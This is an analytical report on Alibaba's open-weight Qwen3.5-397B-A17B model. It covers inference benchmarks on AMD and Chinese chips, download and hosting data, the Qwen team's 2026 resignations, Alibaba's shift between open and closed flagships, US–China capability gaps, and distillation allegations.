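AMD also announced support on 16 February, for its MI300X, MI325X and MI35X chips. Its post gives eight active experts out of 64 as an example, far from this model's ten out of 512, but the instructions it contains are for the right model. Four days later, SemiAnalysis began testing it on the MI355X. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* compares how many tokens per second each GPU processed at a given speed for each user:

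| Speed for each user | 20 February | 16 April | 19 May | Gain since February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 1,259 | 3,906 | 4,861 | 3.9 times |
| 30 tokens per second | 859 | 3,278 | 4,449 | 5.2 times |
| 40 tokens per second | 192 | 2,476 | 3,660 | 19 times |
| 50 tokens per second | Not possible | 1,765 | 2,959 | – |

The hardware stayed the same, so all the improvement came from software and settings. The 19-fold gain in the title is misleading, though, as SemiAnalysis partly acknowledges. In February, the system could barely reach 40 tokens per second per user, and only by devoting eight GPUs to four users. A gain of four to five times is a fairer summary. The figures also count input tokens as well as output tokens, and the test has eight input tokens for every output token, so they can't be compared directly with NVIDIA's 936.

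Running each copy of the model on two or four GPUs instead of eight probably contributed more to the gain than improvements to the kernels, because the GPUs then spend less time exchanging data. SemiAnalysis credits most of the gain to three kernel improvements, but AMD's engineers reported that these raised throughput by 4.6%, 30% and 1.9%, or to about 1.4 times its original level when combined. Throughput at 20 tokens per second per user had already tripled by April, though the comparison is rough because the loads differed.

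A single setting can make just as much difference. The table gives vLLM's results for one user with AMD's 4-bit version on one MI355X, in tokens per second:

| Set-up | Prompt of about 200 tokens | Prompt of about 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended attention kernels | 119 | 117 |
| The kernels vLLM chooses by itself | 116 | 19 |
| Recommended kernels, drafting three tokens, 8-bit cache | 219 | 188 |

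The model loses more than 80% of its speed over this range with the automatically chosen kernels, but hardly slows down with the right ones, as its designers intended. Testing only a short prompt would not reveal the slowdown.

Drafting made the model 1.8 times as fast on the short prompt. The earlier arithmetic gave only 1.3 times for uncompressed weights. With the experts stored at about four bits and everything else at 16 bits, the extra experts needed to check a draft take less time to read, and the same arithmetic gives 1.9 times.

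### Huawei and Moore Threads

US export controls limit which NVIDIA chips Chinese companies can buy, so support for domestic chips matters to them. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, announced on 19 February that its MTT S5000 could train and run Qwen3.5, including in a 4-bit format. TechNode's *Moore Threads completes full adaptation of Qwen3.5 model* (2026) reports the company's claim of "improved inference performance" but gives no figures.

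Huawei's Ascend chips have much better documentation. The vLLM guide for Ascend lists the servers each version needs:

| Server | Memory | Original, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 800 A2 | 8 × 64 GB | 4 servers | 2 | 2 |
| Atlas 800 A3 | 16 × 64 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8 × 96 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The original therefore takes 32 chips on the A2, compared with eight H200s. In the guide's accuracy check, the 8-bit version scored 96.74% on GSM8K, so the Ascend software evidently calculates correctly, at least on short problems. The guide explains how to run a speed test but gives no results. A company choosing between Ascend and NVIDIA would have to run that test itself, because it can't work out the cost per token from the number of servers.

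### What the download counts show

Qwen3.5 was at the top of Hugging Face's ranking of open models by 24 February, according to GMT8 Press' *One Thousand Quests 3.5, Hugging Face, and the top ten open source* (2026), a machine-translated news item. It was still in demand nine months later. The table combines November figures from Qwen's Hugging Face page with older counts from other pages. One of these, for the 9B model, dates from June and appears in abusyafii's *Models*, a user's list of favourites.

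| Model | Downloads in a month | Likes | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 837,000 | 1,580 | November 2026 |
| The same, Qwen's 8-bit version | 144,000 | 195 | November 2026 |
| The same, NVIDIA's first 4-bit version | 292,000 | – | August 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 904,000 | 653 | November 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.2 million | 1,580 | June 2026 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 81,500 | 813 | November 2026 |

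Download counts don't show how many people use the model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files in a model's folder, so an automated test or a restarting server can add to the total without fetching all the weights. If all 837,000 downloads had been complete, Hugging Face would have sent out about 675 petabytes of the model in a month, which is hard to believe. The total can also understate use, because a company that downloads the model once and copies it to 100 servers may count only once, and people who use ModelScope or a hosted version don't count at all.

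The figures are better for comparing models, though a single company's automated system can still distort the comparison. The 397B model appears far more popular than the Qwen3 model it replaced, but much less popular than the 9B. A total for all Qwen models would therefore mostly reflect the small ones.

By June, Hugging Face listed 65 quantized versions of the 397B model, including one from Intel with about 37,000 downloads in a month. These are repackaged copies, and creative changes are more common among the smaller models. One user trained a version of the 27B model to imitate Claude's reasoning, and it has 2,880 likes on Hugging Face, compared with 1,580 for the 397B.

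### The smaller models and who uses which

Qwen released the medium-sized models (122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B) from 24 February, and the 9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B by early March. The 27B and the four smallest are dense. The 9B's files take up 19.3 gigabytes, about a fortieth of the size of the 397B's. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reports that in Alibaba's tests the 9B beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120B on most language tests, though not in reasoning or coding. The 27B generally scored higher than the 35B-A3B but needs far more computation.

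Most researchers chose these smaller models. Yap steered the 35B, Glasseek trained the 9B, and Tseng and colleagues pruned the 122B and the 35B. Even Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, a set of tools for inspecting features inside its models, covers the 27B and 2B but not the 397B. Experiments that require many training runs take too much compute at full size. Researchers used the 397B mainly when they wanted the best possible result, as Mercor did for office work and NorthCUA for computer use, or when they needed a strong teacher model, as AI Singapore did.

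### Hosting and retirement

For many users, a hosted copy was the practical choice. Artificial Analysis found no outside provider on 17 February, though it presumably didn't count NVIDIA's service, which was meant for developers to try the model. Ollama, best known for software that runs models on users' own computers, also offered Qwen3.5 from its cloud and let people use it in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

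By the autumn eight providers offered the model, but not all offered the same version. Featherless lists an 8-bit version with a context window of 32,768 tokens, an eighth of the original model's. That is well below Qwen's recommended minimum, and a hard problem could use up the whole window before the model finished reasoning.

Hosts can also drop the model when demand shifts to other models. Doubleword retired it on 30 October 2026, eight and a half months after its release, and requests to it there stopped working. Doubleword recommended the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B as a replacement.

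## Did Alibaba keep releasing its best models openly?

Alibaba released its best models openly only some of the time. In February 2026, it released the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which was about as good as its best closed model. From April, its strongest models were closed. In August it published the weights of a flagship for the first time, but in November it launched the next flagship without releasing the weights. Its smaller models have stayed open throughout.

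Alibaba had long kept its most advanced models closed and opened most of the others. In September 2025, for example, it launched Qwen3-Max with closed weights and Qwen3-VL with open ones, as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* describes. Qwen3.5 made that division less clear, because the open-weight model scored higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 28 of Alibaba's 40 language tests, and the Plus version was the same model offered as a hosted service.

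### The resignations of March 2026

Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead, resigned 16 days after the launch. Just after midnight Beijing time on 4 March, Lin posted on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Willison credits Lin with a key role in Qwen's open releases from 2024 onwards, so the news raised fears that Alibaba would stop making them.

Alibaba confirmed the departure in a letter to staff on 5 March, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chiefs exit*. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reports that Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned on the same day as Lin, and that Hui Binyuan, a coding specialist, had left in January. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* incorrectly lists Hui, who left before Lin, among those who followed him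 out.

The total number of departures is less clear. Caixin (2026) counted Lin and three other team members, while *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* cites a report of four others. Several younger researchers reportedly resigned too.

Lin gave no reason for leaving. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, adapted from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, gives the fullest account. It describes a plan to split the Qwen team by function, into groups such as pre-training and post-training, and merge these with other teams in Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research arm. Lin had wanted to bring the language, image, video and code teams closer together. Employees complained that management had told them little about the plan.

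A rumour spread that Hao Zhou, a new recruit from Google DeepMind, would take Lin's job. Willison thought something like this had triggered the resignation but had not confirmed it. 36Kr learned that Zhou's formal role was still under discussion, though many employees expected Zhou to run post-training. There were also rumours that Lin's departure was involuntary. 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted a resignation on 3 March, but Lin may still have been under pressure to go.

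The team was also short of resources. At an emergency meeting on 4 March, employees asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when they could not get enough themselves. The core Qwen team had just over 100 people, while ByteDance's equivalent group reportedly had nearly 2,000. In January, Lin had said publicly that the team was "stretched thin" and that meeting delivery demands took up most of its resources. Such a team might well have struggled to build a flagship while maintaining a large family of open models.

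China Daily reported that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised staff in an internal email that the company would keep to its open-source strategy and invest more in AI. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) also reported this promise. The promise did not specify which models would be open, so Alibaba could keep it by publishing only small ones.

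One investor told 36Kr that losing the group could set Qwen back by six months to a year, but Alibaba released its first open Qwen3.6 model six weeks later and a much stronger closed flagship in May.

### A business built on selling tokens

On 16 March, Alibaba placed its AI work in a new group called Alibaba Token Hub, led by Wu. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* lists its five units: Tongyi Laboratory, a business selling access to models, the Qwen assistant, the Wukong work platform for companies, and a unit exploring new applications. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* reports that Tongyi Laboratory became a full business unit in April and that Alibaba added a unit called Token Foundry in June.

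The Standard's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI focused business group* says the move followed questions about Alibaba's AI strategy after Lin's exit. But Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) gives a commercial reason: demand for AI agents was soaring and Alibaba was losing ground to start-ups. Wu expected annual revenue from cloud and AI to pass $100 billion within five years, with paid access to models as the main source of growth, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). In May, Alibaba Cloud repeated Wu's forecast that its model and application services would soon bring in more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) a year.

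This gave Alibaba a stronger reason to keep its best models closed. It earns money when customers buy tokens from its servers, but nothing directly when they run downloaded weights on their own hardware or another company hosts those weights.

### From Qwen3.6 to Qwen4

The first models after the reorganisation seemed to confirm the fears. By 2 April, Alibaba had released three closed models in three days: an image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. The previous Omni model had been open. Digital Today reported that Alibaba Cloud justified the change with download figures showing that the Omni series was less popular with developers. That reason could hardly apply to the main Qwen models, which are very popular.

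Later in April, Alibaba openly released two small Qwen3.6 models. The table shows the main releases from Qwen3.5 to early December. Dates for the open models come mostly from Qwen's release list.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 February | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | Closed | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 27B | 16 and 22 April | Open | Apache 2.0 |
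| Qwen3.7-Max and Plus | May and June | Closed | – |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 12 August | Open, text only | Custom |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 26 August | Open | Custom |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Closed | – |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December | Open | Apache 2.0 |

When Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July, it promised open weights and called the model "second only to Fable 5", Anthropic's best public model at the time. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* that Alibaba had published no scores to support this. The scores it published in August were less flattering. In Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8-Max beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 tests, loses on 14 and ties on one. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the model came fifth on Artificial Analysis's index and second among open models.

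Still, it beat the closed Qwen3.7-Max on all 31 tests in its model card, so Alibaba had published the weights of its best model. But unlike the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, the download can't take in images or let users turn thinking off. The open Qwen3.5 could do both, so the gap between the free and paid versions had widened.

### What the Qwen3.8 licence restricts

The licence had become stricter too. According to an eWeek article from August 2026, a company needs a separate agreement with Alibaba if it offers the large Qwen3.8 as a service or as part of an AI work assistant, and its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period. Internal use is exempt whatever the company's revenue, and so are some single-purpose tools. A hosting company with $80 million in annual revenue could sell access to Qwen3.5 without an agreement, but it would need one for the large Qwen3.8.

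eWeek's conclusion that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll" is therefore too strong, because most large companies would use the model internally. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) is closer when it calls the licence a "platform play", since the restriction falls mainly on firms that compete with Alibaba's own services. Forkast also describes it as a break with an Apache 2.0 era. That is true of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but Alibaba had released the largest open models of the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 generations under custom licences as well.

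### Are Qwen4-Max's weights available?

No, Alibaba was not doing so as of early December. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba is keeping that model's weights closed. The article's summary contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights.

The launch post doesn't mention publishing Qwen4-Max's weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Alibaba could still release them later, as it did nine days after the hosted Qwen3.8-Max came out, but it had announced that release in advance. For Qwen4, it promised only small and medium-sized open models, as TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* also reported. The first arrived 18 days later. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*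 (2026) describes a model that accepts images and video and has optional thinking, so Alibaba did not remove features from it as it had from the large Qwen3.8.

### Overtaken in nine weeks

Qwen3.6-27B came out 65 days after Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and scored 45.8 to the larger model's 45.0 on the same version of Artificial Analysis's index. That lead is too small to show that the smaller model was better, but it has only a fifteenth as many parameters. Its weights take up about 54 gigabytes, compared with 807 for the larger model, though it needs more computation per token because it is a dense model.

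The closed models moved further ahead. In May, while that version of the index was still in use, Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It also largely fixed Qwen3.5's worst fault, hallucination. The rate fell from 88% to 23%, partly because Qwen3.7-Max declined to answer more than half of the questions.

By August, even small open models scored close to the largest ones. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this model was one point behind both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

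Prices for the flagships also fell. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Its output price is only 25% above the $3.60 Alibaba charged international customers for the open Qwen3.5 in February. Qwen4-Max comes first on just 4 of the 16 tests in Alibaba's own launch table, but a customer would now need a good reason to choose the February model instead, such as wanting to run it privately.

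### What the successors kept of the design

Qwen3.8 is largely a bigger Qwen3.5. Its card lists the same 3:1 mix of Gated DeltaNet and full-attention layers, the same number of experts per layer and the same vocabulary. But Qwen3.8 has 92 layers instead of 60, and each expert is four times as large. Together these changes account for the sixfold increase in parameters (4 × 92/60 = 6.1).

The KV cache grew much less. With 23 full-attention layers and four key-value heads in each, it needs:

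23 layers × 4 heads × 256 entries × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 94,208 bytes per token

That is about three times as much as Qwen3.5 needs, for a model six times the size.

Qwen4 changed more. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, reports that it keeps Gated DeltaNet but adds QSA, a form of sparse attention. Qwen4-Max also has 328 billion "N-gram" parameters on top of its main 2.4 trillion. These let the model look up stored numbers for common short runs of tokens, called N-grams, instead of working them out each time. It also has four channels, controlled by gates, for its residual connections, the shortcuts that carry information past a layer and make deep networks easier to train. Most models have only one.

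It is also sparser, with 71 billion active parameters, or 3.0% of the main total, compared with 4.3% in Qwen3.5. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average task cost $1.67, down from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max, because tokens were cheaper and the model used fewer of them.

### Retreat, or a line split by size?

In April, there seemed to be strong evidence that Alibaba was retreating from open releases. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, wrote that Alibaba was withdrawing the open access it had once offered, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* later described a continuing shift from open to closed models. Qwen researcher Chujie Zheng had said on X that the flagship always came first and that releasing less competitive small models was not particularly urgent. Ding (2026), in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, reported a financial motive,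 explaining that closed models let Alibaba charge more users directly while fierce competition was hurting its e-commerce business.

But Cheng says open models also bring in business, because they attract developers whose feedback improves the models and whose employers may later buy services from Alibaba Cloud. The article adds that this benefit is hard to measure. eWeek describes the same route for Qwen3.8, where a developer starts with the free 27B model and moves to the paid flagship when a project outgrows it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba had opened more than 460 Qwen models and that other people had made over 300,000 models from them. These are Alibaba's own figures, and they count small models as much as large ones, so they don't show whether its best work is open.

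Alibaba's releases since April look more like a split by size than a general retreat from open weights. It has kept publishing models of up to 35 billion parameters under Apache 2.0, but has kept its flagships closed, except for one in August whose weights it released with restrictions. Competition may have contributed to that exception, since Alibaba promised the weights days after its Chinese rival Moonshot released Kimi K3.

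None of the Apache 2.0 models in the table released since February has more than 35 billion parameters. The large Qwen3.8 is hard to use as a replacement for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B because, even at about four bits per weight, it would take up about 1,275 gigabytes, more than a server with eight H200s can hold. A company that owns such a server and wants a large Qwen model without licence restrictions still has to use Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which may be one reason people were still downloading it in November.

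## What does the release show about US–China competition in AI?

Qwen3.5 shows that in February 2026 a Chinese company could give away a model that came close to US models less than a year old, but not that China had caught up. In Alibaba's launch table, the model is roughly level with US rivals that were two to three months old, but on a broader index from Epoch AI it falls just short of a US model that was ten months old. Its efficient design clearly contributed to these results. How much it also gained from the output of US models is still in dispute.

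### The rush before the holiday

Five Chinese companies released major models in the three weeks before the Lunar New Year on 17 February. The table lists these models with the main US releases from the same weeks. The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index and come from Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models.

| Model | Company | Release in 2026 | Weights | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
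| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January | Open | 148.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February | Closed | 155.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February | Closed | 155.3 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 11 February | Open | 146.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 11 February | Open | – |
| Doubao 2.0 | ByteDance | 14 February | Closed | – |
| Qwen3.5 (tested as Plus) | Alibaba | 16 February | Open | 146.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February | Closed | 156.6 |

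Epoch recalculates all its scores as it adds results, so Qwen3.5-Plus has 146 here and 147 in another edition. The 90% confidence interval for its score is 143 to 153, so the order of the three Chinese models is unreliable. The gap between them and the US models is more reliable. Epoch puts the average gap between the best open and closed models from January to May at 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

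DeepSeek had made Lunar New Year an important time for AI releases. It released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and many people called it a "Sputnik moment" for the United States, according to Just Security. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max eight days later, on the eve of the holiday. In February 2026 the industry was expecting another DeepSeek model, so a company that waited risked being overshadowed. DeepSeek did not release V4 until 24 April.

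The rush had at least as much to do with rivals inside China as with the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so consumers there choose mainly among Chinese chatbots, and Alibaba's Qwen app was trailing ByteDance's Doubao. Earlier in February, Alibaba had given out coupons for buying food and drink within the chatbot. According to Baptista's Reuters report on the launch, the giveaway led to a sevenfold rise in active users, despite some technical problems. Coupons may not keep people for long, but ordering a drink through a chatbot is a simple agent task, the kind of work Alibaba was advertising Qwen3.5 for. Alibaba could offer it easily because, unlike Moonshot and Zhipu, it already owned shopping and delivery services.

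### Turning scores into months

To calculate the lag of open models, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged four months from January to May 2026.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores, and it counts an open model as level if that model wins in as few as 5% of the recalculations. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months. In Epoch's separate comparison of Chinese and US models, which treats scores within one point as equal, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

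Qwen3.5 was further behind than the average for the best open models. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.3 on the same index and came out on 16 April 2025, so by the strict rule Qwen3.5 was ten months behind on the day of its launch. Another method is to convert points into time. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Qwen3.5 was 9.8 points below GPT-5.3-Codex:

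9.8 / 14 × 12 = 8.4 months

The results differ partly because progress comes in steps. Suppose the US record reaches 150 in August and 154 in November. A Chinese model that scores 149.9 the following February is six months behind, because the US passed that score in August. An extra 0.2 points would halve the lag to three months, because the US didn't pass 150.1 until November. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 instead fits smooth lines to both countries' scores and measures the distance between them. This avoids the jumps but assumes steady progress.

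### Why launch tables make the gap look smaller

Qwen3.5 averaged 71.6 on Alibaba's 40 language tests, compared with 72.3 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 little more than two months before Qwen3.5 came out. Judging by those scores alone, Alibaba was about that far behind OpenAI.

A US government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how such an impression can arise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's set of tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of them to check that it was running the model properly. These are some of its scores:

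| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private puzzles) | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| PortBench (private, translating programs between languages) | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% | 39 |

One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch also reports that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and gives such tuning as a plausible reason.

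But the public tests in this table are also easier, and that alone would shrink the gap. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then puts ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high on any task. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on tasks where DeepSeek succeeds 50% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 9 percentage points where DeepSeek succeeds 90% of the time, because GPT-5.5 should reach 99%. Scores around 90% can therefore be close even when the models differ greatly in ability.

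CAISI's eight-month figure is for DeepSeek, and it would be wrong to apply it to Qwen3.5. Still, several of the tests in Alibaba's table have the same ceiling. In Epoch's list, Qwen3.5 also did much worse on the year-long vending-machine simulation than its launch scores would suggest.

All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the real lag may be longer than any published figure.

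### Has the gap closed since?

Estimates from the rest of 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind US models, with no clear trend. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the scores of the best US and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. That gap in scores is compatible with a lag of several months.

The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills. In July, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that same month, performed well below the newest US models on such tasks.

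Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimates that China's open-weight models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the same site in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, pointing to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

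We can't infer from these numbers what would happen if US developers slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The other is derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or the output of US models. If the US-derived part is large, Chinese progress would slow when US progress did. The explanations for Qwen3.5's quality therefore also matter for predicting the effect of a US slowdown.

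### Did a shortage of chips make it efficient?

US export controls limit China's access to the best AI chips, and domestic chips have not made up the shortfall. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that takes three months at Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger, if the software worked equally well on both. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and Huawei's best chips use more power for the same work.

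Qwen3.5 probably took relatively little computing power to train. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, pretraining Qwen3.5 on that many would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 18 times as much. Alibaba says it used many more tokens for Qwen3.5 than for Qwen3, but if it used twice as many, GPT-5 would still have taken nine times as much computing power. This calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have been a large part of the total for both models.

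The model is consistent with the idea that scarce computing power forces Chinese developers to be economical. It has few active parameters and uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers, and much of its training arithmetic was done in 8 bits. Qwen employees also complained in March that they could not get enough computing power. But any company that sells tokens wants them to be cheap to produce, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is also a mixture of experts. The leading US companies don't publish the designs of their closed models, so outsiders can't check whether Chinese models are more economical.

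Users also save less than they might expect from the price lists. CAISI compared the cost of solving the same tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Efficiency did not remove the need for chips. Alibaba has not disclosed what hardware it trained Qwen3.5 on, so the model's success does not show that Chinese chips can replace NVIDIA's. Washington announced still tighter limits on chip sales in November, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

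### What open release explains

Releasing the weights helps explain why people outside China use Chinese models, though it explains little about how good the models are. A US company that would hesitate to send its data to Alibaba can run Qwen on its own servers. Alibaba also doesn't have to use its scarce chips to serve these users, because they or their hosting providers supply the hardware.

There is some evidence that this worked. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. Airbnb uses Qwen, and AI Singapore has used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B itself as a teacher for a smaller model. Developers elsewhere had few alternatives of the same quality. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, more than five points below Qwen3.5-Plus. But Alibaba has since kept most of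 its flagships closed, so it evidently doesn't consider popularity with developers a good enough reason to release its best models openly.

### How much came from distillation?

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. A developer sends thousands of questions to a strong model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how developers can use their models' output to build competing models.

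In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek. Alibaba was not named in this first round of complaints. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

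In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly disguised their requests by sending them through resellers and proxies, and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

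China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "unfounded". AsiaOne reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

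Distillation is more convincing as "one factor" than as "the core", at least for a model like Qwen3.5. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.03% of 36 trillion pretraining tokens, so they could hardly replace pretraining, and they would not supply the model's architecture. They could matter a great deal in post-training, though, where a few good examples can greatly improve a model. NorthCUA raised the 9B model's score on desktop tasks by more than seven points with about 3,000 long, verified examples. A company with millions of answers from Claude or GPT could improve many skills in the same way and avoid much of the cost of finding out how to solve hard tasks.

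### Is there evidence about Qwen3.5 itself?

The published accusations do not establish that Alibaba used distilled data for Qwen3.5. In their summary, the US agencies name R1 and V3 as the models DeepSeek trained this way, but for Alibaba they name only the "Qwen family". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists which US models each company targeted, but that list would not show which version of Qwen was trained on their answers.

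Alibaba researchers have openly described using US models. In an April 2025 paper cited by AsiaOne, they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. This shows that people at Alibaba had used the method, but the paper came ten months before Qwen3.5 and did not involve a flagship model. The AsiaOne article also describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University training Qwen2.5-72B on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. Anyone can train an open model, so such projects are not evidence of what Alibaba did.

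Qwen3.5's training data quite plausibly included output from US models, given the period the agencies describe and the 2025 paper. Alibaba could settle much of the question by describing its data, but it has not published the promised technical report.

### A Chinese model on a US government website

Eight days after the agencies published their advisory, the Federal Register, a US government site that publishes proposed regulations, turned out to be offering a Qwen search tool for browsing public comments. The tool disappeared on 16 September, around the time people began posting about it, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), another Reuters story.

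The story does not name the version of Qwen, so it is not evidence that the government used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. A search tool would rarely need such a large model, so a small Qwen model is more likely.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, said no federal body should use a Chinese model because doing so increases dependence on China. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the risk depended on whether data had left the government's systems and reached servers controlled by Alibaba. Warner's test is more useful for security. The comments were public anyway, and a model running on a government server does not need to contact Alibaba.

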